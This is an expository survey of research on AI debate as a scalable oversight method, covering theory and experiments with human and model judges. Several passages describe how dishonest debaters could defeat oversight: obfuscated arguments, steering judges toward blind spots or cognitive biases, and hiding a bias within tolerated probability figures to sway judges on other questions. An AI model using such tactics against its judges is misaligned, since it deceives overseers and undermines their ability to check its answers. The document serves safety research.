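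Another approach keeps the majority vote but overturns it when the minority looks more convincing. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran discussions among three different models on 1,754 questions, and 686 ended in a two-to-one split. The model in the minority was right in 175 of these, about one in four. When a language model read the discussions and chose a side, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, probably because it was prone to the same mistakes as the majority.

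A small statistical classifier did better. It used features such as whether the dissenter had held firm and whether the majority had offered new arguments, along with another model's ratings of the reasoning. When it overturned a vote to one side or the other, the decision helped about 81% of the time. However, He and colleagues tuned how readily it intervened to maximise the gain on the same questions they used to report its results, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

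### Consensus when there is no agreed answer

All these comparisons require a way to decide when two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers and multiple-choice options, but two good summaries of an article may not share a sentence. Choi and colleagues suggest counting responses as agreeing if they have a similar meaning, which software can estimate by comparing numerical representations of the texts. The result depends on how similar two texts must be to count as one answer. A loose threshold can merge "the treatment works" with "the treatment works for some patients", and a strict one can split a real majority into several small groups.

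In their test on news summaries, Choi and colleagues compared the best participant's summary in each round with a reference summary, rather than holding a vote. The scores barely changed between rounds. These scores measure shared wording, so they give little information about whether discussion made the summaries more accurate or useful.

People disagree about the answers to some questions. In three of Kohli's four collections, 100 people had labelled each item, and "right" meant agreeing with the most common label. When people are divided almost evenly, that label is more like a poll result than a fact. A vote among models could still be useful if it showed how divided people were, but on the first set of sentence pairs, disagreement among the models correlated only 0.30 with disagreement among people. All nine models can therefore agree on a question that divides people.

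Models can also differ from people in the same direction. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés fitted various jobs, and compared some of the ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, so if one model rated an applicant higher than the humans did, the other usually did too. Averaging more models would leave most of that difference, and the ratings alone can't show whether the models or the humans judged the applicant better.

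Occasionally the models are right and the official answer is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested gave the same answer to one multiple-choice question and were marked wrong because of an error in the test. Their agreement was a good reason to re-examine the question, but someone still had to work out the answer by other means.

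## What debate before a judge guarantees in theory

A vote fails when most of the models share a mistake, but in a judged debate one model that notices the mistake can be enough, because its task is to expose the other side's errors to a separate judge. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves, a problem now known as scalable oversight. Later researchers proved theorems about how much a weak judge can learn from two strong debaters and how much work the debate takes.

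### The proposal of 2018

The basic game has four steps:

1. Both models see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. That model wins and the other loses, and training makes the winning behaviour more common.

The debates take place during training, and afterwards the model can answer without an opponent. People don't have to judge every training debate, because another model can learn to predict their verdicts.

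Suppose two models, usually called Alice and Bob in papers on debate, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of points for and against each place, but doesn't need one if the debaters are ideal, because each has already picked the strongest objection available.

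The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a lying model tends to lose, and the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues think the claim should be tested by experiment, since it may hold for some subjects and judges but not others.

Board games give some reason to think debate can help a weak judge. A beginner can't tell whether a move by a champion Go program is good. But if a second copy of the program plays the best reply it can find, and they play to the end, the beginner only has to count the score. The 2018 paper also includes a small test with images of handwritten digits. Two programs competed to convince a classifier that saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The pixels were genuine, and debate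 needs some evidence like this that neither side can fake.

### What a weak judge can decide

To find the limits of the idea, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple program, *H*, that can do only short calculations. "Short" means that the number of steps is polynomial, or at most a fixed power of the size of the problem. They assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The more often the debaters can reply, the harder the questions that *H* can settle:

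| Statements | Question the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does *H* accept *q*? | P |
| One, by Alice | Is there an *x* for which *H* accepts (*q*, *x*)? | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | Is there an *x* for which *H* accepts (*q*, *x*, *y*) whatever *y* Bob replies? | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number, in turn | The same pattern, continued over many turns | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The time can be enormous, because a memory of *n* bits can pass through 2^*n* different states. When the rules limit the number of turns, one such problem is deciding which side wins from a given Go position if both play perfectly.

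A debate can reduce a huge calculation to one small check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are actually 172. She must also say how many are below 512. If she gives the true figure, 97, her claim implies that there are 76 primes from 512 to 1,023. Bob replies that this count is wrong, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. Each round halves the range, so after ten rounds Alice is defending a false claim about a single number, for example that 1,023 is prime. The judge, who until then has only added and subtracted, checks that number and finds that 1,023 is 3 × 341. A debate about the number of primes below 2^100, which has 31 digits, would take only 100 rounds.

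The theorem describes ideal debaters, and Irving and colleagues don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take the theorem as a sign that the models' abilities, rather than the judge's, could limit what debate can solve.

### Cross-examination

The judge in the prime-counting debate still has to follow every round. With cross-examination, one side writes out every step of a computation, the other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. The idea comes from research at OpenAI in late 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described in *Writeup*.

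In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little the judge has to read. They treat the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

Suppose a circuit has three gates and the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1. The first gate computes 1 AND 0, which is 0, and the second computes 1 AND 1, which is 1. The third computes the OR of these two results, so the output is 1. Now suppose Alice claims that the output is 0. If she gives the true values for the first two gates, the third is wrong, because 0 OR 1 is not 0. If she writes 0 for the second gate, the third looks right but the second is wrong, because 1 AND 1 is not 0. In any circuit, the output is correct if every gate's value follows from its inputs, so a false output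 always leaves at least one faulty gate for Bob to name.

If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge reads log₂(*s*) bits to learn which gate Bob has named, one bit for the value Alice gave it, and two for its inputs:

bits read ≤ log₂(*s*) + 3

For a million gates this is about 23 bits, and for a billion about 33. No method could do much better. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^*ℓ* different bits across all the values those bits could take. So if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits.

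The same method works for the judge's calculation. If a judge would need a long computation to decide who won a debate, Alice can write out that computation too, and Bob can point to a faulty step in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that for every problem that efficient debate can solve, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

These figures don't include the debaters' work. For a million gates, Alice has to write a million values and Bob has to check them all. Someone must also first describe the task as a precise computation, which is as hard as writing a specification for a program.

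### Flaws that neither side can find

Most arguments worth debating are too long to write out. In a recursive debate, one debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. Her opponent, Bob, attacks one of them, Alice splits that one, and so on until the judge can check what remains. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. A second model objects that a certain function returns a wrong value, and the first model traces the function step by step. The second model disputes one call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system uses a different version. A person can check the version quickly without understanding the rest of the change.

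Bob can steer the debate to a flaw only if Bob can find it. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which both sides may know that a long argument contains a flaw but neither can find it.

Suppose Alice claims that *x* is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. Both models can run a fast test that shows *x* isn't prime, but there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of the ten subclaims is false, but Bob has no known fast way to find out which. If he picks one of the other nine, the debate continues inside a range with no factor in it, and Alice wins. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 300 such choices, and Bob would have to guess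 right every time.

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so Bob can't expose it by asking more questions. Barnes and Christiano's group had also seen such arguments arise unplanned in experiments, which suggests that training could lead models to make them.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that a debater with the right answer can always get the better expected payoff with a strategy that runs in bounded time. The method drops recursion and returns to cross-examination. Alice writes out the full argument in steps small enough for Bob to check each one.

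Some of the steps are human judgments, and people don't always give the same answer to the same question. The protocol therefore works with probabilities. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out in this form:

1. For each step, Alice states the probability that the result is "yes", given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number, and the two together decide whether the step counts as "yes". Neither side can control the draw.
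3. Bob can stop the debate at any step where Alice's probability looks wrong.
4. The judge then samples that step many times. Bob wins if the average differs from Alice's figure by more than a set tolerance, and Alice wins otherwise.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last step gives the verdict.

The number of samples in step 4 depends on *K*, which measures how strongly small errors in single judgments can change the final answer, and not on the length of the argument. The judge takes 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K*. Even for *K* = 1, that is about 20 million judgments of one disputed step. No group of people could supply that many, so the theorem is useful for showing how the number of judgments grows with *K*, but not for planning a real debate.

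The other drawback is the length of the argument. A model that writes software would have to document every part so thoroughly that the text already answered every possible criticism. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, natural attempts to restore recursion also bring back the obfuscated arguments.

### Prover–estimator debate

The paper on prover–estimator debate keeps the recursion but changes Bob's task. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

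1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward if the answer matches a random draw with that probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
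4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false. A fixed rule then works out whether the larger claim would be true.
5. Alice gains if the result lies in the direction named in step 2 and loses if it lies in the other. Bob gets the opposite.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. At the last level, a human verdict on one small claim takes the place of the random draw.

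Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.3 if the draw makes the claim true and loses 0.7 if it doesn't. When Bob's probabilities for the subclaims also imply 0.7, her average gain is zero. Alice can therefore gain on average only by spotting an inconsistency between two levels of Bob's estimates, or a difference between his estimates and the human verdict.

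This lets Bob defeat the false claim that *x* is prime without knowing where the flaw is. He gives the claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with a 10% chance for each. These estimates are consistent, so Alice can't attack them. Whichever range she picks, Bob divides its 10% equally among the ten smaller ranges within it, giving each 1%. By the time a person checks a single number, Bob puts the chance that it is a factor at almost zero. It almost certainly isn't one, so Bob wins.

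An honest Alice can still win, but only if the argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, and exactly one is false but nobody knows which. Each subclaim then has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so *ρ* is 100. A long mathematical proof is like this. A proof checker can handle it because it checks every step, but a debate that examines only one line of argument can't.

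Alice needs only one stable way to argue, and it may not be the first that comes to mind. A fast test for prime numbers uses a randomly chosen number, and if the number being tested isn't prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices will show this. If *x* is prime, Alice can claim that it passes the test for every choice. Most of these subclaims, one for each choice, would be false if *x* were not prime.

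Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, honesty gives Alice an expected payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. They also prove that for any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that takes not much more computing than Alice's and keeps Alice's average payoff close to what Alice would get from correct answers alone. If Alice has only an unstable argument, Alice loses even when the claim is true, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable.

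The guarantees weaken quickly with depth. With *ρ* = 4 and ten levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed an expected payoff of only about one four-millionth, which training would have to detect among much larger random swings. Bob's work also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion for *q* = 10 subclaims, so *q* has to be very small.

The 2025 version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

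### When an argument is too sensitive

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Bob doesn't estimate probabilities. After Alice splits a claim, Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random to debate next.

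Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that Alice lied about it is at least 17/66, or about 26%. If Alice says that *m* papers support the claim, the chance is at least (*m* − 49)/*m*, and *ρ* is *m*/(*m* − 49).

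| Papers Alice says support the claim, of 99 | *ρ* | Chance of hitting a lie at one level | Chance over three such levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| 55 | 9.2 | 11% | 1 in 770 |
| 66 | 3.9 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 80 | 2.6 | 39% | 1 in 17 |
| 99 | 2.0 | 51% | 1 in 8 |

*The chances are minimums and apply when the original claim is false.*

Bob can repeat the debate to improve these odds. With 66 supporting papers and three levels, about 270 debates, each with one human judgment at the end, would catch a lie 99% of the time. Without debate, the judge would have to check all 99³, or 970,299, small claims. With 50 supporting papers, debate saves the judge hardly any work, because one wrong paper could reverse the result. The protocol lets Bob reject such an argument outright. That seems reasonable when each judgment is a little uncertain, but debate then can't settle close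 questions of this kind, even if Alice has counted correctly.

Prover–estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over many questions, and the strategy that defeats a dishonest Alice may depend on what Alice does. In the newer protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the opponent does. That should make training easier, because neither model has to keep adjusting to the other. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without an assumption about how the judge reaches a verdict. Any protocol that makes no such assumption needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* judgments to find a flaw.

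### Honest debaters with another aim

A debater can win by telling the truth and still use the debate to influence the judge's opinion on another matter. Most questions have many honest arguments that would win, and a model can choose among them. For example, a model that correctly defends a medicine could pick true evidence that also damages a rival company's reputation. The verdict would be right, but the judge would also form an opinion of the rival that the debate was never meant to test.

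Holland and colleagues worked out one case in doubly-efficient debate. Alice, a debater, must state a probability at every step, and the judge allows a small tolerance, which is 1/600 when *K* is 1. If the true probability is 50%, Alice can state 50.1% to hint at "yes" on an unrelated question, or 49.9% to hint at "no". Both figures are within the tolerance, so neither makes her lose the debate. Each step carries very little information, but the total grows in proportion to the number of steps, and doubling the bias quadruples the total.

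As a partial remedy, Bob can look at several steps together and object if Alice's figures are repeatedly off in the same direction. This makes a steady bias riskier for Alice but gives the judge more work. It does not stop a debater from choosing which true arguments to make.

### Judges with blind spots

In all these protocols, the debate ends with a judge's verdict on a small claim. As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the theory of debate defines these verdicts as correct. The theorems therefore guarantee the answer that follows from the judge's opinions on small claims, and that answer is true only if the opinions are.

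A judge's random mistakes are manageable because several people can judge the same claim, but they can still lead a judge to reject true claims. Zhang and colleagues analyse a person who questions a single model and rejects its claim as soon as one check fails. If the person does each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim that must pass 20 checks may be accepted only 36% of the time.

Systematic errors do far more damage. If a cross-examination covers a million steps and the judge is always wrong about one rare kind that makes up 1 in 10,000, there are 100 steps where the judge will err. A dishonest Alice can put the one false step in any of those places, and the judge will approve it even when Bob points to it. A dishonest Bob can attack a correct step that the judge will reject. The judge is right about 99.99% of the steps but could still give the wrong verdict in every debate,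 and asking the same judge again wouldn't help.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata named this problem in a 2026 paper, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. In a talk the same year, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argued that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Letting debaters choose the next subclaim saves the judge a lot of work, but it also lets them choose the question on which the judge is most likely to fail. Debaters may not need existing blind spots if they can create new ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that verdicts can shift towards whichever side uses a technique that triggers a known bias.

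The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body where Voudouris works, had already listed systematic human error as a weak point in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests a possible fix, in which Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to a small fraction *ε* of all questions. With ideal debaters, Alice can then win exactly when some argument for the claim survives every set of errors of that size. If the judge errs on no more than that fraction, Alice can't win with a lie that relies on the judge's errors.

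It is hard to say which set of questions the fraction should be measured over. A judge who is wrong about 1% of everyday questions could be wrong about most of the questions that trained debaters would raise, which may be very unusual. A reader of the post also objected that the questions that matter to any one dispute might be such a small share of all possible questions that Bob could overwrite the answers to all of them, and then no true claim would be safe. It is also unclear how to measure *ε* when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in the discussion was to raise it until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little, but that only shows how much protection is possible while debate remains useful.

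Voudouris proposes juries. If jurors have different blind spots, a debater can't exploit all of them with one argument. But if a debater finds a question that each juror is more likely than not to get wrong, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely, as Condorcet's result implies.

Jurors that are copies of one model can share nearly all their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports an error correlation of at least 0.94 between such jurors for small Qwen3 models on one benchmark, which makes nine of them equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent jurors.

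*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the first tests of juries in debates. When most jurors were copies of one model with the same false belief, a majority vote kept the error, as Voudouris and his co-authors had predicted, and seven jurors did no better than three. The debaters argued for positions the researchers had assigned and did not know what the jurors believed. A debater trained to win could search for questions that jurors tend to get wrong together, so jurors whose errors look independent on ordinary questions might still fail on the ones that decide a debate.

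## Whether debate helps judges find the right answer

The theorems assume that the debaters are ideal and that the judge's verdicts on small claims are correct, so only experiments can show whether debate helps real judges. In most experiments so far, researchers told people or existing models to argue for opposite answers, without training them to win, then showed the exchange to a judge and counted how often the judge picked the right answer. The results conflict, partly because some judges lacked evidence and others lacked skill, and partly because researchers compared debate with different alternatives.

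### What to compare debate with

The simplest alternative to debate is to let the judge answer alone. Another is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. A coin toss usually decides which answer the expert defends, so the expert argues for the wrong one half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses as its baseline a consultant who defends false answers as hard as true ones. The consultant is meant to represent the model that could result, in the worst case, from training on human ratings. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training rewards any answer that sounds true.

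Choosing the consultant's side by coin toss also makes debate look better by comparison. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. With a coin toss, the consultant's answer is right half the time, so the judge is right 65% of the time, the average of 90% and 40%. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it believes. If that answer is right on 84% of questions, the same judge, with the same acceptance rates, is right 82% of the time. A debate that left the judge right 75% of the time would therefore do better than consultancy with a coin toss but worse than open consultancy.

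Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy with a coin toss is probably a weak baseline. Open consultancy is much harder to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that they knew of no public test with human judges in which any scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy by a leading model.

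### When the judge cannot read the source

The first experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long texts. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate the answers, first in one turn and then in two. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues got a better result with experienced human debaters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Only the debaters had read the science-fiction story under debate, which was about 28,000 characters long. They could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked these quotations as genuine.

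After every round the judge gave a probability for each of the two answers, and could stop or ask for another round. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. Going from 80% to 90% sure of the right answer adds 0.17, so it is worth up to three more rounds. The penalty kept judges from asking for quotes until they had seen the whole story.

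Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, a significant difference, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quote, which a more skilful debater would do less often. After consultancies, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge in 52% of the wrong verdicts, and a more skilful consultant would probably do that more often. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, however, debate did no better than consultancy.

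*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) showed that model debaters could help judges too. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and a model picked the most persuasive one. The debates ran for three rounds and again used verified quotes from a story the judge couldn't read. In the final test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
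|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who read a finished transcript judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Chance alone would produce so large a difference about once in a thousand such experiments (*p* = 0.001). When judges could ask questions during the exchange, the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and the questions did not make debate more accurate.

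Khan and colleagues also tested whether persuasive debaters mislead judges. They ran a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four models with various ways of improving their arguments. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with skill, so judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were better. The opposite happened with consultants. Selecting them for persuasiveness mostly improved their arguments for wrong answers, and the judge had no opposing debater to point out what was missing.

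This agrees with the claim behind the 2018 proposal that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the verified quotes matter a great deal. Without them, Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is true. Debate also lost some information, since a model judge that read the full text scored 92.5%. In this setting, debate works partly as a search for the right passage.

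### When the judge sees everything

A person supervising a much stronger model may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow it. Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks, such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science questions, in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. They tested nine tasks with 128 questions each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of different strengths played the judge.

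Debate beat consultancy with a coin toss on every kind of task. On the three tasks with a hidden text, it also beat answering alone for all but the weakest judge. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the comparison with answering alone depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
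| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Debate helped little or not at all in the two middle rows, the only ones that resemble its intended use, where the judge is weaker than the debaters but can still follow their arguments. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training partly explains this. Developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so the judges may have had little training in weighing two opposing arguments.

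The same researchers then tested letting the stronger model choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer as when it had chosen a right one. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it chooses and the other argues against it. Judges did somewhat worse than in open consultancy when the first debater chose the right answer, but much better when it chose a wrong one.

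That trade raises overall accuracy only if the stronger model is wrong often enough. On the tasks with a hidden text, the stronger model chose the right answer 88% of the time, so debate had to add more than seven points to the judge's accuracy on wrong answers for every point it lost on right ones. It gained less than that, and open consultancy gave more accurate verdicts overall. In training, though, wrong answers may matter more than their frequency, because approving one teaches the model to repeat it.

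### A critic who knows more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps weak judges. They used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same model family. One copy of the debater, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and explained why. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution unopposed.

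Judges tended to approve too many solutions, so the researchers scored them by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 for wrong solutions is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's rejections that are justified and the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. F1 for right solutions is calculated the same way from approvals, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

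Debate beat open consultancy by 7 to 16 points on three of the five pairings and made no significant difference on the other two. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairings on mathematics, and debate also improved results on two of them.

| Task | Debater and judge | Full debate | One critique | Open consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
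| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
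| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

*Macro-F1 of the judge. There were about 120 logic puzzles, 980 programming problems and 730 mathematics problems per pairing.*

In the original five pairings, the benefit appeared only when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw the solution alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings that did not improve, the critic and judge were about equally good at judging solutions, so the critic had nothing to add. In a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, the judges in the three successful pairings did some checking of their own in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, as though a second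 opinion had made checking unnecessary. Because there were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, this is more a plausible hypothesis than an established rule.

Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without two additional rounds of rebuttal in 94% to 99% of cases. Debate mainly helped judges catch errors. The share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed.

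On mathematics with the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge scored 0.641 from the solution alone (last column of the table). Consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer unopposed, lowered the score to 0.535, and this drop accounts for about two thirds of debate's lead over consultancy. The gpt-oss judge scored as well on mathematics from the solution alone as it did after a debate. On logic, and on code with the stronger Qwen pairing, debate beat both consultancy and the solution alone by a wide margin.

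Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, raised two objections. The first was that macro-F1 might favour debate only because debate makes judges approve less often. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five successful pairings. All the gains were significant, so the effect is real but smaller than the macro-F1 scores indicated, especially in mathematics. The second objection was that a critic who is free to agree is not an opponent, and that the set-up resembles a grader with an assistant more than a debate.

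The second objection is harder to answer. On programming problems, the stronger Qwen judge recognised 87.5% of the cases it should have when the critic was right, but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop arises because critics err on harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably often accepting the critic's view without checking it, despite instructions to check for itself. The transcript review can't rule this out because its rates cover only correct verdicts. Copying a better-informed critic works well as long as the critic is honest, and the critic in these experiments had not been trained to mislead.

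### People who already hold a belief

Judges usually have an opinion on a question before they hear a debate about it. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps people with mainstream or sceptical views judge contested factual claims, and found that it made their judgements more accurate.

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues followed with a larger set of experiments on 507 people. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Someone who believes this will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

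Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (*p* = .028). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate percentages match a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. A group that small would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time by guessing. Accuracy also started well below 50%, so part of the rise could come from people who had held a false belief, became unsure and guessed. The result is better evidence that debate makes people doubt false beliefs than that it leads them to the truth.

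Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related question that the debate had not covered. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. More confident judges were right more often. Of all the people who had read a debate on the question they answered, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Khan and colleagues had found the same pattern with verified quotes. Keeping only the verdicts with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% and still left 65% of the questions decided.

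Combining several people's verdicts helped most. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (*p* = .028) when votes were weighted by each person's confidence, and from 43.1% to 62.5% when votes counted equally. The researchers calculated these results afterwards from individual verdicts, not from real group votes. When groups did meet and talk after reading the debate, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after.

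### Model judges and their panels

Model judges read the same debates with mixed results. Without any planted belief, they already knew most of the answers.

| Judge | Before the debate | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
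| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only the first and last changes are significant. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance, but it also lost accuracy after consultancies, and that drop was significant.

Carro and colleagues then wrote either a true or a false general belief into the judges' instructions. When the belief was false, Claude Sonnet 4 started at 13.1% and fell to 8.1% after the debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because they told each model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if given strong reasons. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

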